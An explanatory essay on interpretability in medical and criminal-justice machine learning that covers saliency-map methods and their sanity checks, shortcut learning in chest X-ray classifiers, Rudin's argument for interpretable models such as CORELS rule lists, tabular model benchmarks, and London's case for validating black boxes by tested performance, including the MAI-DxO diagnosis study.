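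Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works with patterns instead of pixels. A convolutional network, the standard type of image classifier for most of the 2010s, turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records how strongly a learned pattern is present at each location. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps $A^k$ from a late layer, where the patterns are complex enough to represent parts of objects, and gives each one a weight equal to the average gradient of the class score $y^c$ over its $Z$ cells:

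$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad L^c=\text{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k\Bigr)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map $L^c$ shows only evidence in favour of the class. A bright area means patterns there raised the score for that class.

A made-up network has a grid of two by two cells and two feature maps. One map responds to white haze and has a value of 3 at the lower left. The other responds to a metal marker and has a value of 1 at the upper right. If their weights are 0.5 and 1, the heat map shows 1.5 at the lower left, 1 at the upper right and zero elsewhere. In networks that average each feature map and then add up the weighted averages, such as DenseNet-121, the heat map values sum to the class score apart from a fixed constant, provided negative values are kept. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) conclude in *Can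 saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that the map only rearranges the score over the image and is not independent evidence for it.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The DenseNet that Chapagai and colleagues trained reduces a 320 by 320 pixel image to a final grid of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. Software smooths the grid before displaying it, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

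### Models that relied on shortcuts

The best argument for saliency maps is that they have helped researchers catch models that relied on something other than disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Pneumonia was far more common in the images from Mount Sinai (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the same mix of Mount Sinai and NIH patients.

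To find out whether a network could tell the hospitals apart, researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps for this network highlighted the corners of the image and a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. These well-known maps came from the hospital detector, although they are often taken to show what the pneumonia model used. They showed that the images contained information about which hospital they came from. Removing the token wouldn't have removed that information, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image could each be used to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

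Another experiment showed, without heat maps, that pneumonia models do exploit such differences. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from the same hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

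DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) used saliency maps more directly in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so they could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive images taken mostly from scientific papers and websites and more than 100,000 negative ones from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals.

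The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the shoulder region. DeGrave and colleagues edited the images to test whether these features affected the predictions. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the positive X-ray's marker and fell for the other. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds.

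The researchers also trained generative networks to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed markers and altered the image borders. Together, the maps, edits and generated images are strong evidence, while the maps alone would only have suggested where to look.

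A heat map has no obvious way to display a shortcut that involves the whole image, such as its contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect one cue each, and found that differences in sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative images in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset. Zech and colleagues had a similar problem at Mount Sinai, where the emergency department's scanners stored images with black and white reversed. They discovered this by looking through the images themselves.

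### Scrambling the model

A map that highlights a marker is useful only if it would have looked different for a model that ignored the marker. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and made a new map after each step. In another test, they trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels but could not have learned what the objects look like.

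Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map after every parameter had been replaced, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Both methods gave pictures much like those of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the model. A developer who used either one to debug a network would have seen the outlines in the input image.

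Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of the scores became random almost as soon as the top layers were scrambled, but a person could still recognise the test image's bird in the map several steps later. This is because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, and with a black baseline that difference is the picture itself. Someone who judges the map by eye may therefore conclude that the network found a bird.

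These results depend partly on the test images. If a photograph contains a single bird, an edge detector and a perfectly faithful map may both outline it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. It also passed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which applied the test to chest X-rays. Of the eight methods tested, five failed on a pneumothorax dataset and two on a pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM passed on both.

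Failing the test is a good reason to avoid a method for that kind of image. But passing is a minimal requirement, since it shows only that the map depends in some way on the model's parameters. Theorems about gradient explanations establish further limits on what those explanations can reveal.

### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

A saliency map used to find a lesion should be bright where the lesion is. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods on three types of convolutional network. Two radiologists drew reference outlines of ten kinds of finding on the test X-rays, and three others did the same task independently to provide a human benchmark. One measure was the overlap with the reference outlines. The other, the hit rate, was how often the brightest point of the map fell inside the reference outline.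 The main comparison covered only findings that the network had correctly detected, so that missed diagnoses would not count against the maps.

Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 did best overall, but its hit rate was on average 29% below the radiologists', and its overlap with the reference outlines was about a quarter lower. It did badly on small or irregularly shaped findings, and its hit rate for lung lesions was 66% below the radiologists'. But for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its outlines overlapped the reference better than the benchmark radiologists' did. The maps could be poor even when detection was accurate. The network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's brightest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

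Arun and colleagues compared saliency maps with an even simpler alternative, the average position of the disease across all training patients. This average, which is the same for every patient, located pneumonia better than seven of the eight saliency methods. A network trained to draw boxes around pneumonia beat all eight. A hospital that wants to know where the disease is should train a model to locate it, if it can pay for the outlines that such training requires.

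They also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the methods scored between 0.18 and 0.64 for pneumothorax, while two networks trained to draw outlines scored 0.98. Two classifiers with similar accuracy may rely on different parts of the image, and faithful maps should then differ too, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem.

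The same caution applies to the comparison with radiologists. A map that misses the lesion may describe the model badly, or it may accurately describe a model that uses something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. Sundararajan and colleagues had found the same difficulty with every experimental test they could think of, so they chose a method by its mathematical properties. Agreement with radiologists measures plausibility more than faithfulness, and the maps in the COVID-19 study were useful because they differed from what a radiologist would have marked.

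### Newer image models

Many recent classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and treat each patch as a token. They calculate attention weights that determine how much each patch draws on the others. Attention rollout combines these weights across layers into one map, although *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that the method has no theoretical justification. Researchers have also adapted Grad-CAM to these models by arranging the patches as a grid.

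Studies disagree about whether Grad-CAM or rollout works better. On blood cells and breast ultrasound, *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) got its most faithful maps from Grad-CAM with DINO, a transformer pre-trained on unlabelled images, while a version of rollout gave scattered ones. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) found the opposite on factory images. It deleted the parts each map ranked highest and tracked the model's confidence, which should fall quickly if the map is faithful. On this test, where lower scores are better, rollout scored 0.221 and Grad-CAM scored 0.492, no better than a random ranking at 0.480. The two studies used different models and images, so a hospital can't assume that a method validated on one transformer will work on another.

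Three-dimensional scans are even harder for Grad-CAM. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Only 37 highlighted the correct slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The radiologist rated the attention maps from the paper's own transformer higher.

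Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a saliency map can show that a particular prediction is wrong. They trained a DenseNet and a vision transformer on NIH images and examined 303,768 decisions by each model, using data from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Both models passed the scrambling test. On the Stanford findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map was inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for the DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

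Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a warning of likely errors would have been valuable. Chapagai and colleagues calculated how strongly the map for each flag was concentrated on the chest. The DenseNet's maps were about equally concentrated there whether the flag was right or wrong. Adding this measure to the model's own confidence made practically no difference to error detection, and the results rule out an AUC gain above 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced the share of wrong flags to 42.1%, and keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by maps in the same way slightly increased the share of wrong flags.

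This is the most relevant evidence so far against using heat maps as an alarm, but the measure was crude. It recorded whether the heat was on the chest, not whether it was on the correct lung. No doctors read the maps in this study, though separate trials do include clinicians.

Saliency maps are less reliable for models that write text about an image. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested medical models of this type in three ways: whether their maps overlapped the marked findings more than they overlapped misplaced boxes, whether the maps matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. All of these models failed at least one test. Classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, which is some of the better recent evidence in favor of saliency maps for ordinary classifiers.

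### Where the model looks and what it does there

Rudin objects that even an accurate saliency map shows only which part of an image a network uses, not how the network uses it. In her example, a photograph of a husky, the map for the correct label, Siberian husky, looks much the same as the map for "transverse flute", because both highlight the dog's face. A reader who saw only the first map would think the network's answer was well founded.

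Grad-CAM adds up all the feature maps, so the sum at each location does not record which patterns contributed. In the made-up network, the lower left had a value of 1.5 because of white haze, but the heat map would have been identical if the pattern there had been a plastic tube. Zech and colleagues describe a realistic case. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, which is visible in many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A network could learn to detect tubes and would then miss patients who had not been treated yet. Its maps would still be bright over the affected side of the chest, where a doctor would expect them to be.

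Defenders can reply that location is sometimes enough. A bright spot on a metal token or in the corner of the picture is a reason to investigate however the network uses it, because no disease is there. Selvaraju and colleagues report that Grad-CAM maps do differ between classes in many pictures, such as one with a cat and a dog. In their experiments, untrained people could use maps that combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to pick the better of two networks that had made identical predictions. Grad-CAM also works on an existing network, whereas an earlier technique required engineers to rebuild the network, which raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

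DeGrave and colleagues go further and argue that hospitals should not deploy such models without explanations, because testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works at both. For example, a network can identify a patient's sex from an X-ray at almost any hospital. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, the network can use sex to improve its accuracy without detecting the disease. But sex is another cue that a heat map may not reveal, since the evidence for it can lie in parts of the chest that a doctor would also examine.

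Their generated images come closer to answering Rudin's objection, because they show what would have to change in the picture as well as where. The classifiers' outputs reliably changed on these images. But the generative networks had learned how two collections of X-rays differ, not how the classifier makes its decisions, so a visible change in an image may not affect the classifier's output. To check whether it did, DeGrave and colleagues had to go back to editing one feature at a time.

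## The case for replacing the black box with an interpretable model

Rudin's objection to saliency maps is part of a broader argument for replacing black boxes with interpretable models in high-stakes decisions.

### The argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the black box completely, people could use the explanation, which they can read, and throw the black box away. So any explanation that people still need alongside a black box must differ from it somewhere.

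Those differences can mislead people. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of prisoners is wrong about the other 10%. A prisoner who can't tell which group he is in has reason to doubt both his explanation and the black box. Rudin also thinks ProPublica's journalists mistook the features in their surrogate for the ones COMPAS uses.

The objection that an explanation can't fully match the black box works best against surrogate models, which imitate it. A parole board with both models can run them on one prisoner and see whether they agree, although they may agree for different reasons. Other explanations don't try to imitate the black box. For example, the counterfactual that a prisoner would have scored below 50 with fewer priors can be exactly true, however complicated the model is. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds. A person needs to know which change would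 be easiest for them, but developers rarely know that, and the answer may change once the person starts trying.

A patient might still accept an imperfect explanation in exchange for a better diagnosis. The argument therefore depends heavily on Rudin's claim that simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data are tables of meaningful facts. Rudin has worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit without finding a high-stakes one that needed a complete black box, but acknowledges that some may exist.

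Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, noticing problems in the data and correcting them.

### A three-rule list for rearrest

Rudin's main example comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, which Rudin co-wrote. Their program, CORELS, produced this model of whether someone will be charged with a new crime within two years:

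1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three priors, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three priors, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Suppose the 32-year-old man whose age a clerk mistyped as 22 has two priors. The second rule would apply to him, and if someone showed him that rule, he could see that his age had been entered incorrectly.

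Most programs build such a list one rule at a time, choosing whichever rule looks best at each step. They can't tell how far the result is from the best possible list. CORELS instead searches all the lists it could build from a fixed set of conditions. It gives a list $d$ with $K$ rules the score

$$R(d)=\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda K$$

and looks for the lowest score. For rearrest, $\lambda$ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be worth including.

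The roughly 122 available conditions can form about 1.8 million three-rule lists and more than $10^{20}$ ten-rule lists. CORELS avoids checking most of them. The first rule that applies to a person settles the prediction, so later rules can't correct an earlier rule's mistake. Every list that begins with the same $K$ rules therefore has a score of at least the mistakes made by those rules plus $\lambda K$.

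For example, suppose the best list so far has three rules and misclassifies 33% of people, for a score of 0.345. Another, unfinished list has two rules, which already misclassify 34% of people. Its score can't be lower than 0.35 whatever rules come next, so CORELS discards it and every list that starts with those two rules.

CORELS also skips any rule that would apply to less than a fraction $\lambda$ of the cases, and if two unfinished lists contain the same conditions in a different order, it extends only the better one. When no list is left to extend, it has proved that its best list is optimal. On data about police searches for weapons, with $\lambda$ at 0.01, it found the best list in 0.008 seconds and then needed about 70 seconds to finish the proof. With $\lambda$ at 0.0025, the whole run took about 27 minutes.

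The proof applies only to the training data, the chosen $\lambda$ and lists made from those conditions. Another type of model could be more accurate, so Angelino and colleagues compared several types on records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. The rule lists made correct predictions for 66.5% of people they had not been trained on, and COMPAS did so for 66.0%. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been correct about 54% of the time.

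The rule lists had the advantage of being trained on people from the same county. A fairer comparison is with eight other models trained on the same records, including a logistic regression and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), and there too the differences were not statistically significant. Angelino and colleagues also report that Dressel and Farid (2018) roughly matched COMPAS with a logistic regression that used only age and prior convictions.

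### Point scores and additive models

Doctors have long used scores that they can add up by hand. RiskSLIM, a program by Ustun and Rudin, chooses the points for such scores by optimisation, allowing only small whole numbers and penalising each additional item. In a talk, Rudin described one result, 2HELPS2B, which estimates the risk of a seizure in critically ill patients from six items. A patient gets one point for a previous seizure and two for brief rhythmic discharges on an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A total of three points means a 50% risk.

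According to Rudin, the score is as accurate as black-box models, and it reduced EEG monitoring time per patient by 63.6%, which let hospitals monitor 2.82 times as many patients. This is good evidence that a readable score can be useful in a hospital, though it doesn't show that a black box would have been less useful. Using the score also requires someone who can recognise the patterns in the EEG.

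An additive model allows more detail. It gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

A doctor can see from the curve for age how much the model adds to its prediction at 50 or 80. Like LIME's linear fit, the model misses interactions between features, unless the developers add terms for pairs of features.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) gives the best-known example of why interpretable models are useful. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital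 that followed the rule would have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

A neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the misleading rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and others like it that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model that was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. This model did learn the asthma rule, but as a separate term that doctors could see and correct or remove without changing the others.

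Bastani and colleagues used a surrogate tree to find a similar problem in their diabetes model, so developers don't always need a readable model to find such faults. But correcting the surrogate would not have corrected the black box. With either kind of model, somebody has to know enough medicine to realise that the pattern is dangerous.

### Networks that compare images with examples

For images, Rudin proposes a different standard of interpretability. Experts often explain a classification by pointing to part of a picture and saying what it resembles. Chen, Li and colleagues, working with Rudin, built a neural network that classifies images in a similar way.

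During training, the network selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. When it gets a new image, it measures how similar parts of the image are to each prototype and calculates a score for each class $c$:

$$S_c=\sum_k w_{ck}\,s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity to prototype $k$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight. A user can see the matching parts, similarities and weights that the network used to calculate the score. Rudin reports that the networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on, though harder to train.

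A prototype network answers part of the objection to saliency maps, because it shows the user what a highlighted area resembles as well as where it is. But many layers of an ordinary neural network still compute the similarity. If the network matches a shadow on an X-ray to a shadow in an earlier patient, a radiologist can't tell whether the match is based on shape, brightness or something added by the scanner. A prototype network is more readable than an ordinary network, but much less readable than the rule list.

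Concept whitening, another method from Rudin's group, changes one layer of a network so that each concept chosen by people has its own direction in that layer. Rudin reports no loss of accuracy, but developers need example images for every concept.

### Why a simple model may be among the best

In Broward County, very different types of model did about equally well. Rudin attributes this to the data allowing many good models. These models form the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's. If the set is large and varied, Rudin expects it to often include a readable model.

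Recidivism data are likely to allow many models with similar accuracy. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently after release, and a model that uses only those facts cannot predict both outcomes correctly. The data are also limited. The accuracy of the Broward rule lists had a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points across test groups of about 690 people, so it is hard to tell whether a small difference in accuracy between models is real or due to chance.

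*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, found that where the Rashomon set (the set of models that perform almost equally well) was large, most methods performed similarly and accurate simple models existed. This suggests that developers should run several standard methods first and search for a simple model if the results are close. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), from the same group, found across 19 datasets that good models make up a larger share of simple model types than of complex ones. It argues that developers who suspect noise in their data should expect simpler models to do well.

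None of this guarantees that a simple model will be good enough in a particular case. That also depends on how much extra error is acceptable. Allowing three more percentage points of error means more simple models qualify, but it can also mean 30 more wrong predictions per thousand people.

The Broward data also show predictive multiplicity. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on ten overlapping parts of the data. Seven runs produced the list above, and three produced a list with an extra rule that predicts rearrest for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. A 24-year-old with two priors would get opposite predictions from the two lists, and may see that as a reason to appeal. But Rudin sees the choice between good models as an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) extends CORELS to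 find all the near-optimal lists.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Results from Georgia are less favourable to Rudin. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) compares models using data on 25,835 people released on parole there. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, predicted correctly for 74% of the test group. LASSO, a form of logistic regression that can drop features, was correct for 71%, the same as a neural network. A single decision tree was correct for 69%, and with 64 leaves it wasn't very readable.

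Three percentage points is about 230 people in that test group. But Ingram and colleagues didn't try an additive model or an optimal rule list, which might have narrowed the gap. The data also include facts that a parole board could not know when deciding on release. One of these, the percentage of days the person was employed while on parole, was the most important feature in the decision tree.

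*A Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Model for Recidivism Prediction* (Chatzistamatis, Tsekouras and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which interpretable models matched black boxes on recidivism data. But its own "interpretable" model is a neural network with SHAP scores, which Rudin would call a black box with an explanation.

Since Rudin made the argument, a new kind of black box, the tabular foundation model, has become the strongest competitor on tables of facts. Developers train these models on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. To make a prediction from a new table, the model reads the known cases along with the case in question, without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) compared one of them, TabICLv2, with older methods on four collections of datasets. The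 table shows average accuracy in percent, with the number of datasets in brackets. The additive model is an explainable boosting machine, and CatBoost is a black box similar to XGBoost.

| Model | CC-18 (69) | TabArena-Lite (38) | TALENT (181) | BeyondArena (98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Additive model | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| CatBoost | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
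| TabICLv2 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The additive model came within two percentage points of CatBoost on every collection and slightly beat it on one. This fits Rudin's claim about the black boxes of 2019 fairly well. The additive model trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, which would matter if the same gap held for a hospital's own patients. All the models had at most 1,600 training cases, so the gap could differ with more data.

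Averages also hide large differences between datasets. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.701 on one dataset, close to XGBoost's 0.716, but on another it scored 0.476 and XGBoost scored 0.942. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking for yes/no predictions. A developer who tries only one readable model may therefore overestimate how much predictive performance such models lose.

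Leaderboards can also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. Many rank models by Elo, a chess rating system based on how often one model beats another, but not by how much. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists TabICLv2 at 1,561 on the TabArena leaderboard, where a standard random forest has 1,000. By the usual Elo formula, that gap means TabICLv2 would win about 96% of comparisons with the random forest. Yet in the tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, its average accuracy on TabArena-Lite was 1.3 percentage points higher than a random forest's.

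Data from new hospitals or later years are a harder test for a model. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which develops tabular foundation models, ranks the company's new model first overall on BeyondArena. But carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best when the test cases came from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. When the largest tables were excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best methods on these tests, and the top performers were black boxes with or without those tables.

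Researchers have also tried to make foundation models more readable. Eisenberg and colleagues use such a model to find past cases similar to a new case, then fit a linear formula that makes the final prediction. Their method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than TabICLv2 on average and beat CatBoost in 266 of 386 comparisons. A user can read the formula but can't see how the foundation model chose the similar cases. A feature with a weight of zero in the formula may still have affected that choice.

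*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that shows how much weight each past case had in a prediction. Its best version was 82.87% accurate on 55 datasets, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the original model. But in tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, the method trailed the newer TabICLv2 by 4.6 points on CC-18.

Rudin replies that such comparisons use fixed datasets, while in real projects people can read an interpretable model, find problems in the data and improve both. That worked in New York, where the algorithms were within 1% of each other. It is less clear that it would make up for a five-point gap, particularly since developers could also train the black box on the cleaned data.

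### Fairness, raw data and trade secrets

A readable model can still be unfair. In Broward County, both CORELS and COMPAS wrongly predicted rearrest much more often for black people than for white people. The CORELS lists didn't use race, but black people in the data were younger on average and had longer records (4.4 crimes compared with 2.6). In Georgia, LASSO's rate of such errors was 20% higher for black people than for white people, and XGBoost's was 30% higher. But the gap between men and women was slightly larger with LASSO than with XGBoost, with women's rate at 46% of men's under LASSO.

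Angelino and colleagues accept that their lists may be unfair, but argue that people can debate fairness more easily when they can see the rules. A defendant's lawyer could ask why a 20-year-old man with no priors counts as high risk when a woman of the same age doesn't, a difference the lawyer could not learn about from a COMPAS score alone.

Rudin's case is harder to make for images and free text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning is much more accurate for images, and uses a looser definition of interpretability for them. That makes it easier to claim that an interpretable model exists, but "interpretable" then means much less for an X-ray than for a criminal record. In the New York project, the data included written repair reports, and the team built meaningful features for its models. A parole board could similarly turn a case file into a table of facts, but if a language model did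 the conversion, the inputs to the board's interpretable model would come from a black box.

Companies also have a financial reason to keep their models secret, since few customers would pay for a three-rule list they could copy. Rudin says COMPAS might well count as interpretable if its owner published it. Some people argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score, but Rudin replies that in a well-designed system, people get a better score by improving what it measures.

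Readable models can also take more computing time and expertise to build, which Rudin considers a small burden compared with the harm of a bad high-stakes decision. To change the incentives, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that anyone can then use, and banning black boxes for certain decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make companies report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under the ban, a company could still sell a black box that was one percentage point more accurate, unless lawmakers decided that a readable model was worth the lost accuracy.

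## The case for relying on tested performance instead of explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that patients should not have to accept a less accurate model unless they get some other benefit in return, and called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". On this view, careful testing protects patients, and a hospital can use a properly tested model without knowing how it reaches its answers.

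### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London starts from how little doctors can explain about why their treatments work. Engineers can say why a bridge will hold because they know almost all the relevant causes, but doctors rarely know that much. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still unsure why it stabilises mood.

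Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, believing this would stop the cancer from coming back, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed the disease and died more often than those who didn't.

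Doctors' judgement is hard to inspect too. When a doctor decides whether a trial's result applies to an older patient with two other illnesses, the doctor draws on associations that may be impossible to put into words, and an equally qualified colleague may decide differently. London points out that people can measure and improve a model's accuracy more easily than a doctor's.

London also reads the asthma example differently from Caruana and colleagues. The model that ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk correctly predicted how likely they were to die given the care hospitals usually gave them, which is what it had learned to predict. The danger came from using that prediction to decide whom to treat at home. A readable model doesn't remove this danger, and London thinks it may add to it, because people who can see the associations may mistake them for causes. That is a fair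 point, but people noticed the mismatch between the prediction and its use because they could read the rule.

London wants regulators to rely on testing instead of explanations and to restrict each model to the tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. Developers should test the model on data from several places and find where its accuracy drops. They should then compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure whether patients do better, and hospitals should keep checking it afterward.

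Marzyeh Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021, based on the weaknesses of explanation methods. According to *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2022), Ghassemi's group accepts that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but not that they can help people judge a single case. A doctor often can't tell whether the explanation of one prediction makes sense, and falls back on intuition. Ghassemi's group recommended thorough validation instead.

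*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Ghassemi co-wrote, proposes that experts certify systems by following agreed protocols to check their predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. The experts would make no claims about a system's internals. The paper distinguishes trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which is practical dependence on a system with a consistent record. DARPA's programme aimed to give users the right amount of trust through explanations, but Afroogh and colleagues think reliance is the better goal. They agree that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

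### A system that outscored doctors

The strongest recent example for this view is a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while physicians with textbooks and online references correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The researchers include Marco Tulio Ribeiro and Scott Lundberg, who introduced the explanation methods LIME and SHAP, but the argument for using this system would rest on its accuracy in these tests.

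*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the test works. The system gets two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test that the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper makes up a realistic result, because answering "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. A third language model, the judge, grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

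MAI-DxO is one language model playing a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, the language model o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. With the panel, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795. A doctor could read the panel's discussion, but the system's score doesn't depend on anyone reading it.

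The gatekeeper and judge are also black boxes, and the researchers checked them the way London recommends. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge on five, usually because the judge had been too strict. These errors are too few to explain a gap of 47 percentage points.

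So the test is good evidence that the system beats individual generalists at naming the disease in cases like these, but much weaker evidence that a hospital should use it. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not include specialist teams, to whom a generalist would normally refer such patients, or show that anyone's health would improve. The comparison matters a lot, since physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the hard cases right. For a remote clinic with one general practitioner, 36% may be the right comparison for the system's 83%. A large teaching hospital would need to compare the system with its own specialists.

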